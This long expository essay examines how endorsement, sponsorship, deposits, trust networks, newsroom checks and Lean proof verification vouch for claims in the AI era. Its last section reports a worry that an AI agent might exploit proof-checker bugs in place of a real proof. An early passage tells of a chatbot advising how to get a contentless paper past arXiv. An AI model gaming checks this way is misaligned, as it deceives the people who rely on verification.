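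## Personal endorsement as a condition of entry

A journal that can't read every manuscript could instead ask whether anyone reputable knows the author. Several communities already accept a newcomer's work only after an established member has vouched for the newcomer. An endorsement takes minutes, while a referee's report takes hours. The endorser may also know things about the author that the manuscript doesn't show.

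### How arXiv endorsement works

arXiv requires authors to have an endorsement before they post their first paper in a subject area. For years an email address at a university or research institute was usually enough. Since 21 January 2026, as Jones (2026) reported, first-time authors have needed the approval of an established arXiv author in their field. Mathematicians can skip this step, according to *Math Endorsement*, only if they have both an institutional email address and an earlier arXiv paper that a co-author submitted.

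Chatbots had helped to make arXiv's institutional email rule useless. According to the Data & Society essay, the son of arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it wrote a professional-looking paper with no technical content, suggested arXiv, and advised registering with an institutional address. Alumni and hospital staff often have such addresses too. Paul Ginsparg said the growth in submissions came mainly from new submitters.

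An author who needs an endorsement gets a six-character code from arXiv and sends it to a qualified colleague, who enters it on a form and either endorses the author or declines. According to *How do I become an endorser?*, endorsers typically need two to five arXiv papers of their own, posted between three months and five years earlier.

An endorser vouches for very little. arXiv asks endorsers either to know the author or to look at the paper, and to check that it suits the subject area. They should refuse an author who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, but arXiv doesn't expect them to read the paper closely or confirm that it is correct. On a server with the same rule, a colleague endorsing Marta Lind would be confirming that she is a geriatrician writing about geriatrics, not that the vitamin pills prevent falls.

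Endorsers also risk very little. arXiv keeps their names private, so readers of a bad paper never learn who endorsed its author. If an endorser abuses the system, arXiv can suspend that person's right to endorse, but a busy professor might not mind losing it. Authors face much heavier penalties. CERN Courier reports that after the one-year suspension for unchecked AI output, arXiv often accepts only work that has already passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

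Some endorsers require more than arXiv does. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus, who has received more requests since generative AI arrived, publishes his conditions in *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*. He asks for a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity and a complete draft, which he skims and then runs through an automated AI review. Some authors without contacts post their endorsement codes on public forums and ask any qualified stranger to use them, and the resulting endorsements look the same to arXiv as those from a thesis adviser.

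The stricter rule has not stopped the growth. arXiv received about 26,000 submissions in September 2025 and 40,363 a year later, a rise of 55%, compared with about 26% over the previous twelve months. Growth might have been faster without the rule. But only newcomers need endorsement, and they need it only once in each field. After that, they can post as often as arXiv allows.

### Two papers a month

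On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at a time. Moderators used to decide for themselves when to slow down a prolific author. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave the main reason. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), he said that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the volunteer moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks. arXiv also complained of "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several articles.

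The biologist Prachee Avasthi objected that arXiv had identified a small group and then restricted everybody. Avasthi (2026) points out that the limit counts only the person who submits a paper, not the co-authors, so a paper mill can rotate submitters. A laboratory with three papers ready after two years' work, or a student posting thesis chapters, is more likely than a paper mill to reach the limit. Rejected papers also count, so one doubtful decision by a moderator uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid the limit by having different members submit.

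That loophole helps honest laboratories as well as dishonest ones, which weakens both the complaint and the rule. Five co-authors can post ten papers a month between them. The purpose of limiting a voucher is to reduce the number of papers that one reputation backs, and to do that the limit would have to count each paper against everyone who signs it.

Avasthi would prefer arXiv to screen papers automatically. Papers that link their claims to raw data, code and version histories would go through quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that such tools have a short useful life, because AI systems improve and users react to whatever arXiv does.

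October, the first month under the limit, had a record 42,152 submissions. Times Higher Education reported that prolific authors defended their output, saying it could be explained. October's total was 4.4% higher than September's, but October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, the monthly total had grown by nearly 3% a month on average. One month is too little to show whether the limit slowed submissions.

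If the heaviest users had produced a large share of all submissions and had obeyed the rule, October's total should have dropped sharply. Either they never accounted for much of the total, or they spread their papers among co-authors. Dietterich's complaint could be true in the first case, since a few hundred very poor papers can take more of a moderator's time than thousands of ordinary ones. At two papers each, October's submissions came from at least 21,000 people, far more than moderators could know personally.

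### Academy members as sponsors

The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), a leading American journal, gave its sponsors much more power than arXiv gives endorsers. Until 1995, outsiders could publish there only through a member of the academy. The journal then opened a direct route with ordinary peer review, but kept two routes for members. They could "contribute" their own papers and choose the referees, or "communicate" other people's papers and obtain the reviews for them. PNAS printed the member's name on the article, so the sponsor's stake was public.

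David Rand and Thomas Pfeiffer (2009), in *Systematic Differences in Impact across Publication Tracks at PNAS*, compared citation counts for papers from the three routes. On average, papers that members contributed were cited less than communicated papers or direct submissions, but their citation counts varied the most. Among the most-cited tenth of each group, contributed papers received the most citations, followed by communicated papers and then direct submissions.

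Members may therefore have let through weak papers that ordinary referees would have stopped, along with bold ones that those referees would have rejected out of caution. Fame could also explain part of the result among the most-cited papers, because researchers tend to read and cite eminent scientists. Citations measure attention, so the study can't show whether the sponsored papers were more often wrong.

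A sponsor who chooses the referees can easily get a bad paper approved, even if every referee is honest. At the earlier miss rate of 30% per referee, two independent referees both approve a bad paper 9% of the time, but a sponsor who asks six and needs only two favourable reports will get them for 58% of bad papers.

In 2009 the biologist Lynn Margulis communicated a paper to PNAS by Donald Williamson, which argued that caterpillars arose when insects interbred with velvet worms. Scientific American reported that Margulis had gone to six or seven referees to get the two or three reports needed. Other biologists attacked the paper at once, and PNAS published a rebuttal within months. Her sponsorship was public, but her reputation survived because it rested on decades of other work. That September, PNAS announced that it would end communicated submissions in July 2010, and said that the Williamson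 paper had nothing to do with the decision.

### Bug reports and patches

Open-source software projects, which let anyone propose changes, depend on volunteers much as peer review does. curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports looked like AI-generated junk and only about one in twenty described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour or more. At those rates, volunteers spent at least 30 hours for every genuine vulnerability reported.

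curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, which removed the reason to send in a guess. By April Stenberg was describing a different problem. There was less junk, but there were many more reports, a lot of them very good, and they took up hours of the day. AI systems had improved over the same months, so the end of the payments can't take all the credit. No endorsement rule would have helped with this second problem, because able people were sending real flaws.

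In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp and now develops the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool for deciding who may contribute to a project. Each project keeps a plain text file of usernames. A trusted contributor can add a newcomer by posting a short comment, and can denounce someone, which blocks that account. The software can automatically close patches from people who are not on the list. Each project decides whom to trust and on what grounds, and projects can read one another's lists.

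Ghostty adopted the tool, but adoption doesn't show that it worked. A useful test would compare, before and after adoption, how many newcomers' patches a project accepted and how many hours its maintainers spent on those it didn't accept. Shared lists also make mistakes more harmful. If ten projects copy one another's denunciations, a single quarrel can shut a developer out of all ten, and the copies will look like ten separate judgements.

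Vouch keeps out strangers, but a patient attacker can earn trust first. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems, in 2021. Jia Tan did mostly useful work for more than two years, became a co-maintainer, and would have passed any test based on past contributions. In early 2024, Jia Tan slipped a backdoor into two releases. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it only because he looked into why remote logins were taking half a second too long.

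### Deposits instead of endorsers

A project could also require strangers to pay a deposit, which they get back if the flaw they report is real. Suppose the project pays $500 for a genuine flaw. Someone with a 5% chance of being right expects to earn $25 from a free report, so it is worth sending even if it took ten minutes to write. With a $125 deposit, the same person would lose about $94 on average. Reporting is profitable on average only when the chance of being right is above 20%, and a careful researcher with an even chance still expects to gain about $188.

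Unlike an endorsement, a deposit doesn't require a contributor to know anyone, and it applies to every report. An endorsed contributor can send a hundred bad patches before anyone removes that person, whereas a hundred bad reports would cost $12,500 in deposits. Deposits therefore avoid the problem of one reputation backing too many claims.

Deposits work badly without a reward. After curl stopped paying for reports, a volunteer reporting a flaw out of goodwill would have risked $125 with no chance of payment. The sum also means much more to a student in Lagos than to a consultant in Zurich. If the project keeps lost deposits, it profits from calling a real flaw invalid, so the money should go to somebody else. Stenberg considered charging a fee but thought it hostile for an open project, and curl had no way to handle the payments.

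### Limiting how much trust a member can pass on

Endorsement has a weakness that deposits lack, because a person who has been let in may be able to let in others. arXiv's instructions to endorsers don't limit how many newcomers each may approve. An impostor with a few papers could start endorsing after three months. If every impostor endorsed ten more and the process repeated each quarter, one mistaken endorsement could lead to 10,000 impostors in a year. Each would still have to get papers past the moderators, which in practice is the main obstacle.

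The programmer Raph Levien designed a system for Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in 1999. Members certified one another, and Levien's software used the certificates to decide which accounts to accept. It gave a fixed amount of trust to accounts known to be trustworthy. Each accepted account used up one unit and could pass the rest only to people it had certified, up to a limit that shrank with distance from the starting accounts. The software found the distribution that accepted the most accounts, which mathematicians call a maximum flow.

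Suppose a founder has 13 units and certifies Ann, Ben and Cal. Members one step from the founder can receive at most four units each, and members two steps away at most two. Ann certifies Dee and Eli, and Ben certifies Eli and Flo. Cal certifies Gus, who is honest, and Mal, an attacker who has created and certified 1,000 fake accounts.

The founder keeps one unit and passes four to Cal. Cal keeps one, gives one to Gus and two to Mal. Mal keeps one and has one left, enough for a single fake account. The software accepts all eight honest members, Mal and one fake. If one certificate from an accepted member had been enough, all 1,000 fakes would have got in.

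Mal can do slightly better by tricking Cal into certifying the fakes directly. Cal still has only three units to pass on, so at most three bad accounts get in. In general, trust reaches a bad account only through an honest member who has mistakenly certified one, and that member can pass on at most their limit minus one. The maximum number of bad accounts is the sum of these amounts over all the members who were fooled.

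| Honest members fooled | Fake accounts created | Most bad accounts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gus | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cal | 1,000 | 3 |
| Cal | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Ben and Cal | 1,000 | 6 |
| The founder | 1,000 | 12 |

An attacker gains nothing by creating more accounts and has to fool more members, or members closer to the founder. Advogato started with 800 units and set limits of 200, 50, 12, 4, 2 and 1 at successive steps, so fooling a member four steps out let in at most three bad accounts. This protection matters more now that an AI system can run thousands of plausible accounts, though AI also makes it easier to fool each honest member.

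The guarantee limits only how many bad accounts get in, and one can be enough to do harm, as the XZ Utils backdoor showed. The limits can also exclude honest people. If Cal certifies the fakes directly, Gus competes with them for Cal's three units and may be left out. A certificate from Ben, who has units to spare, would secure Gus's place. Members at the edge of a network have fewer connections to fall back on, so a tight limit hurts them most.

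### Able people whom nobody knows

Requiring endorsement does the most harm to good researchers without contacts. Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the January rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. But an endorser can't easily tell an unskilled stranger from a skilled one without reading the paper, and arXiv doesn't ask endorsers to do that. A self-taught mathematician or a researcher at a small college abroad may have sound work but know nobody who could endorse it.

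Invented figures can illustrate how many good papers an endorsement requirement might exclude. Suppose 1,000 unknown authors each submit a paper, 50 of the papers are good, and a moderator needs ten minutes for each. Reading them all takes about 167 hours. If 60% of the good papers' authors and 10% of the others find an endorser, moderators receive 125 papers and spend about 21 hours, but 20 good papers never reach them. Moderators save roughly seven hours for each good paper lost. Many scientists would gladly spend seven hours to save a good paper, but arXiv's volunteer moderators may not have the time.

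arXiv's reply is that people without an endorsement can still post their papers on their own websites or submit them to journals. That is true, but journals are short of referees too, and a paper on a personal website has few readers. A better reply is to give strangers another way in. An author might show a paper that a journal has accepted, which arXiv already demands from people returning after a suspension. A software project can let a newcomer discuss a problem or fix something small before anybody vouches for them. A refundable deposit could serve people who have money but no contacts, and waivers could help those with neither.

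Endorsers could also consider strangers, as Monperrus does, although his AI review may reject unusual work from a good outsider. The people best placed to do this gain nothing from it. If arXiv named endorsers whose newcomers went on to do good work, they could earn some credit for endorsing strangers. Naming them for the failures as well would put their reputations at stake, but would probably make them endorse only their own students.

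### AI agents with reputations of their own

So far a person has always done the vouching. Traxia, a scheme proposed in June 2026, would instead have AI agents stake their own reputations. An operator may earn money from an agent's record, for example if customers pay more for reports from an agent that has rarely been wrong. The operator would lose that income if the agent lost its good record.

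Such a stake matters only if a new name starts with no reputation, because an operator can easily relaunch a disgraced agent under another name. Levien's rule suits this problem because the number of bad agents it accepts doesn't depend on how many an operator creates. But it needs a trustworthy starting point, which for now would have to be people.

An agent's record is also a weaker guide than a person's. Operators can replace the underlying model and keep the agent's name, so the record may describe a system that no longer exists. Many agents may also run on the same model and share its blind spots, so twenty endorsements could amount to one. A registry could partly address these problems by tying each record to a specific model version and counting endorsements from agents that share a model as one.

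## How news organisations vouch for research

Most people hear about a research claim from a news organisation, not from arXiv or a journal. The outlet puts its name on the story, usually adds the reporter's, and promises to correct mistakes. Impostors can abuse this system, as they can endorsements, and AI makes that easier. An older weakness is that hardly anyone who handles a science story can tell whether the finding is true.

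### What each link checks

Marta Lind's university sends its press release to newspapers and wire agencies, such as Reuters and the Associated Press, which sell stories to other outlets. Several newspapers may print an agency's version, and websites may then rewrite the newspapers' stories.

| Link | Main check | Main rule | Who takes the public blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | The data and analysis | Answer for the paper as an author | The scientist, by name |
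| Press office | Whether the release matches the scientist's account | Get the scientist's approval | Almost nobody |
| Wire agency | Names, figures and quotations | Name sources and send corrections to subscribers | The agency |
| Reporter | Who said what, and what an outside expert thinks | Name sources and seek outside comment | The reporter, by name |
| Editor | The headline, gaps in the story, legal risk | Read the story before publication | Rarely the editor who handled it |
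| Outlet | Whether the story met its standards | Publish corrections | The outlet |
| Outlets that repeat the story | Often nothing | Credit the first outlet | Mostly the first outlet |

Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Holding the Line*, describe how newsrooms enforce such rules through training, editing, attribution standards such as the "two-source rule", and published corrections. They explain that these checks fail because reporters on a deadline usually check their own facts, and because fact-checkers, where an outlet employs them, are often junior staff or freelancers who are easily overruled.

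The two-source rule works well for an event that two people saw, such as a fire, but badly for Lind's trial, because she and her statistician would count as two sources although both rely on the nurses' diaries. An outside expert who has read only the abstract can say whether the result is plausible, but not whether the nurses recorded the falls properly. In practice the newspaper can vouch that Lind said what it quotes and that a journal published her paper.

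Outlets that reprint an agency story have even less reason to check it. American courts have often shielded newspapers from libel claims when they reprinted a reputable agency's story in good faith.

### Signed stories and quick corrections

Reporters sign their work, unlike anonymous referees, and can lose their jobs over a single story. News organisations also correct mistakes much faster than journals do, often within hours or days. In a slower case in 2026, The New York Times took just over two weeks to replace a quotation that an AI tool had made up, while the median retraction in recent years took about two years.

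However, a newspaper corrects only its own mistakes. If another team shows in three years that Lind's pills do nothing, the newspaper will still have reported accurately what the journal published, so its own rules won't require a correction. Few reporters would face this situation often. Journals have retracted 12 in 10,000 papers from 2021, so a reporter who covers 100 papers a year would see one retracted about every eight years. Newsworthy papers attract more scrutiny, which probably raises their retraction rate, but a reporter who wrote up a bad paper honestly would still lose very little.

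A reporter therefore has a strong reason to get the quotations right and a much weaker one to make sure the finding is correct. Most reporters couldn't test the finding anyway, except in rare cases, such as when a computer has already checked a mathematical proof.

### News made from other people's text

In 2008 Justin Lewis, Andrew Williams and Bob Franklin of Cardiff University published *A Compromised Fourth Estate?*, a study of how much British news came from agencies and press releases. They examined 2,207 domestic stories in five national newspapers and 402 broadcast items. They found that 60% of the newspaper stories and 34% of the broadcast items came wholly or mainly from agency copy, press releases or both.

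A reader who sees Lind's trial in five newspapers may therefore be reading one agency reporter's work five times. The repetition adds no protection unless one of the newspapers does its own reporting.

The Cardiff figures are old, and AI now lets an outlet publish far more with fewer people. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, describes a business news site where one reporter's name appears on more than 50 stories a day, most of the site's output. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves under ten minutes a story to read the source, call anyone and check the draft, so this is another case of one person vouching for too many claims.

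### Where exaggeration enters

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) found that much of the overselling of research that scientists often blame on reporters was already in the press releases. The researchers collected 462 releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the papers behind them, and 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, and looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers, stronger claims of cause and effect from correlations, and conclusions about people from research on animals or cells.

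| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that had it | News that had it, if the release did | News that had it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Overall, 36% of the stories exaggerated the advice. If exaggeration in the press releases caused exaggeration in the stories, accurate releases would have cut that to about 17%. The study can't prove this link, because some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. It also used the published paper as its baseline, so it missed any exaggeration in the paper itself.

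Lind's press release could exaggerate her findings even if every number in it were correct. Her paper might report that the pills reduced falls in twelve care homes, while the release recommends them to everyone over 70. A reporter who trusts the university would probably repeat the recommendation.

Press officers may exaggerate because they expect more coverage, but Sumner and colleagues found little sign that it worked. Exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get into the news for each of the three kinds of exaggeration, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A modest benefit is still possible, since the difference was in the same direction each time.

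Five years later, some of the same researchers ran an experiment with nine British press offices, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). The offices sent them 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly chose which ones would get suggested changes. Some suggestions brought the headline and main claim into line with the evidence, for example by replacing "wine causes cancer" with "wine may raise the risk". Others added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse any change.

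The researchers then checked 2,257 news items. The news headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to correct the release's claims, compared with 52% for other releases. The main claims in the news matched the evidence at nearly the same rate in both groups, 62% and 60%, and 55% of releases in each group got news coverage.

The effect was small partly because the trial changed few releases. Of the 144 chosen for corrected claims, 55 were already accurate and 30 made no causal claim, and press offices accepted changes to 35 of the remaining 59. When the researchers compared releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after an accurate release and 32% after an inaccurate one. This comparison wasn't randomised, and careful press offices may also differ in other ways. Both it and the randomised comparison suggest that cautious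 releases don't get less coverage.

Press offices may have cared about the criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found fewer overstated causal claims in releases issued after the 2014 paper and no sign of a decline before it. The researchers accept that ordinary fluctuation could explain the drop.

Few readers know who wrote a press release, so a press officer risks little by overselling a finding. According to the Science Media Centre's *Bad media releases to blame for media's exaggerated reporting of health findings*, the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre proposed that journals treat releases as part of the scientific publication, hold authors to account for them, and print letters about misleading ones. Lind would then answer for the advice in the release as she does for the numbers in her paper.

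### The reading list of invented books

Newsroom failures involving AI show which parties in the publishing chain skip their checks. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running record of these failures in the trade magazine Press Gazette. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that didn't exist. A freelancer had used an AI agent to produce it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers.

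Anyone could have found the mistake by searching for the titles. The freelancer didn't, and King Features distributed the list. The Sun-Times then published the section without having its editors read it or telling readers that another company had made it. All three had a reputation to lose, and each seems to have relied on the one before.

The freelancer lost the most, because King Features stopped working with him. King Features lost some standing with the newspapers that bought from it. Readers had trusted the Sun-Times's name on the section, but nobody at the newspaper had checked it. The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and extended its editorial standards to bought-in content.

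### A writer who didn't exist

Margaux Blanchard, supposedly a freelance journalist, sold articles to Wired, Business Insider and several other publications. Wired published one in May 2025 and soon took it down after an unusual payment request made its editors suspicious. The magazine concluded that AI had made the story up. It admitted that the article had not been properly fact-checked or read by a senior editor, as work by first-time contributors normally should be.

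Other outlets kept their Blanchard articles until August. Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, had received a suspicious pitch and alerted Press Gazette. Its reporters couldn't trace many of the people named in the published stories. Business Insider then investigated its personal essays and removed 38 in all, by 19 supposed authors according to The Washington Post.

The commissioning editors failed to establish who the writer was, and they and their magazines were embarrassed. Whoever was behind Blanchard lost an invented name that was easy to replace, so a byline gives no assurance unless somebody knows the person behind it.

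### The impostor at Science

On 19 June 2026, the news section of *Science* published a story about how heartbeats affect the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science writer. An impostor had relied on her reputation, pitching the story with her name and past work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports that the editors and the scientists quoted in the story had dealt with the impostor only by email. Pangram, an AI detector, indicated heavy AI use in the pitch and first draft.

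Other editors uncovered the fraud. Cutts (2026) reports in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked* that two experienced editors at Nature, one of whom knew Williams, became suspicious of a pitch sent in August only after several rounds of emails. They told Williams, who posted warnings online. An editor at Science saw the warnings, and Science removed the story on 16 September, 89 days after publishing it.

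The story seems to have been accurate. Science found no specific errors in it, but two of the quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. The impostor also wrote to scientists Williams had known for years, asking for comments. The fraud therefore got past the checks on identity and sourcing.

Science lost its £1,000 fee, which it has tried to recover, and had to admit publicly that it had been conned. Williams had done nothing wrong, but she told Columbia Journalism Review that she didn't know how many editors now had her on a mental list of people to avoid. Nobody has publicly identified the impostor. The usual theory of reputation assumes that people risk their own names, but the impostor risked Williams's.

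Some of the burden falls on newcomers. Brendan Maher, the Nature editor who warned Williams, said, "I have to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me." In *The age of impersonators and AI*, Looi (2026) says he has heard that Science now insists on a video call with every journalist. He and his colleagues plan to confirm identities outside email, such as by direct message. A call of a few minutes would stop most impostors, though some editors already worry about video filters that disguise a face. Like arXiv's endorsement rule, such calls confirm identity but don't check the work itself.

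### Bylines and experts as false credentials

A fake writer who gets past one editor can get past the next more easily. The name Daniel Robson appeared on more than two dozen articles in Canadian outlets before the news site Türkiye Today raised doubts about him in 2026. Les Perreaux, who edits the magazine Policy Options, told Tobitt's publication that he had accepted Robson's article partly because other outlets had already published him. He called this a "trust cascade" in which "publication itself becomes a credential". The cascades described earlier work the same way, with referees instead of editors.

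The outside experts reporters consult, who are their closest equivalent to referees, can also be fake. A supposed art therapist called Eleni Nicolaou appeared in more than 30 stories, in outlets including Forbes and Vice. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, traced her to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Such companies want links from respected news sites because the links improve their search rankings. They reach reporters through services that match journalists with experts, where AI can answer a question within minutes.

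Most of these invented experts comment on lifestyle topics, and reporters on specialist science desks often know the field. The risk of quoting one is greater at a small newsroom that covers Lind's trial from a press release and one emailed comment. The reporter could check that the expert is real by ringing the university on a number from its website, but Schellmann and colleagues warn that AI can now also fabricate websites and voices.

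### Who pays, and whether corrections earn trust

When an error can be traced to a writer, news organisations often punish that person quickly. In March 2026 the technology site Ars Technica dismissed a reporter who had published AI-generated quotations, and The New York Times stopped working with a reviewer whose AI tool had copied from The Guardian. In May the Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist over fabricated quotations. Journal editors and referees almost never face similar penalties.

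The editors who approved the stories usually kept their jobs. A harsh penalty for the writer may make other writers careful, but it does little to change how an editor who approves thirty stories a day works.

*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond when news outlets correct mistaken posts on social media. Corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet, which gives outlets a reason to correct errors quietly or not at all.

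This seems to be the reverse of what happens to scientists, whose earlier work lost no citations when they reported their own errors. One likely reason is that colleagues in the field can judge how innocent an error was, while a casual reader learns only that the outlet got something wrong. Readers who see no correction usually assume that the story was right, so the outlet looks better than it deserves. The experiment leaves out the case where a rival or an angry source exposes the error, which could damage trust more than admitting it would.

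An outlet has more reason to correct its own mistakes if it expects others to find them. CNET, a technology site, audited its AI-written articles in 2023 after outsiders had found a mistake in one, and corrected 41 out of 77. Outside pressure on British newspapers may also be rising. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* reports that the press regulator IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025, up by a third from 2024, although many complaints don't lead to a finding against the newspaper.

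### When an AI assistant retells the news

Many people now get their news from AI assistants, which summarise reports from several outlets. Such a summary may include the claim that a vitamin pill prevents falls but leave out Lind, the care homes and the newspaper that reported the trial. The reader then can't tell whose reputation would suffer if the claim were wrong.

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the largest test of this problem, carried out with the BBC and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious problems with sources, such as missing or incorrect attributions, in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20% (AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content,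 says major study*).

Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since assistants compete with them for audiences. But they also reported that the assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, although the two studies can't be compared directly.

Later tests suggest that accuracy has improved more than sourcing. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but AI summaries placed above search results did worse. In one question, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that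 Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught the false premise.

A month later NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on American election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but belonged to a political network. A citation helps readers only if they know who is behind the source, and only one answer told them that a cited site was partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that address this problem, so it has a reason to publicise it.

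An assistant that does name a respected newspaper borrows its reputation. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey suggesting that people trust AI answers only as far as they trust the news brands cited in them. If the assistant garbles Lind's result and cites the newspaper, readers may blame the newspaper, which, like Williams, didn't write the words. Its editors never saw the summary and can't correct it.

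The newspaper may also earn less from the reporting. Schellmann and colleagues warn that AI answers can take away the visits to publishers' sites that paid for the work. A newspaper with fewer paying readers has less income to lose over a bad story, so it has less reason to have a reporter spend an afternoon phoning Lind and an outside geriatrician. The company that runs the assistant also has a reputation, but it backs millions of answers a day and has no reporter to send to the care homes.

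## Results a computer can check, and results it cannot

A newspaper can vouch for what Marta Lind said about her trial, but its readers still have to trust her about the falls. A mathematical proof can avoid this problem if it is written in a language that a computer can check, because anyone who doubts it can run the check again. Several of the biggest AI-generated results of 2026 came with such proofs. Others came with partial ones or none, and in one case the companies kept the evidence secret.

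### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. An author writes the statement of a theorem and its proof as separate pieces of code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from a few basic axioms or from something already proved. Most authors build on Mathlib, a public library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed.

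When a computer has checked a stranger's result, mathematicians can use it without asking who vouches for the stranger. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians most love working together "even with people that they never met before".

Lean checks whether the code proves the statement, but people have to confirm that the statement says what the theorem says. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes two lines of Lean that seem to say this. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

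That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose an author accidentally writes a theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so anything the theorem claims about them is trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who heard only that a computer had checked it might think the author had solved a hard problem.

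Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before trusting a Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid when other programs check it?

The third and fourth questions matter because code can be written to fool the checker. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For such proofs it recommends a tool that compares the theorem actually proved with a separate copy of the statement.

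### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Volunteers answered Buzzard's four questions within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how.

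The first question was unusually easy because the statement takes up one line, was already in Mathlib, and had been vetted by experts in Lean and number theory. Loeffler and Stoll's journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before the proof appeared. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore couldn't have worded the statement to suit his proof. Loeffler and Stoll's project had also used zeta and L-functions to prove a classical theorem about primes, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions were wrong.

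Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also exported the proof as a data file of about 62 gigabytes. Checkers read this file and never run the original code, so malicious instructions hidden in the code could not affect them. One independent checker accepted the proof in 28 minutes, and another, called con-leche, accepted it in just over three.

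These checkers are much closer to independent than two referees reading the same manuscript. Different people wrote them, some in different programming languages, so to pass them all, a false proof would have to exploit a flaw they all share. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and helped expose several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner hadn't seen one do so unless asked.

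Breitner wrote con-leche that summer to deal with the problem. It comes with a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. That leaves fewer places for a shared error, though everyone still relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

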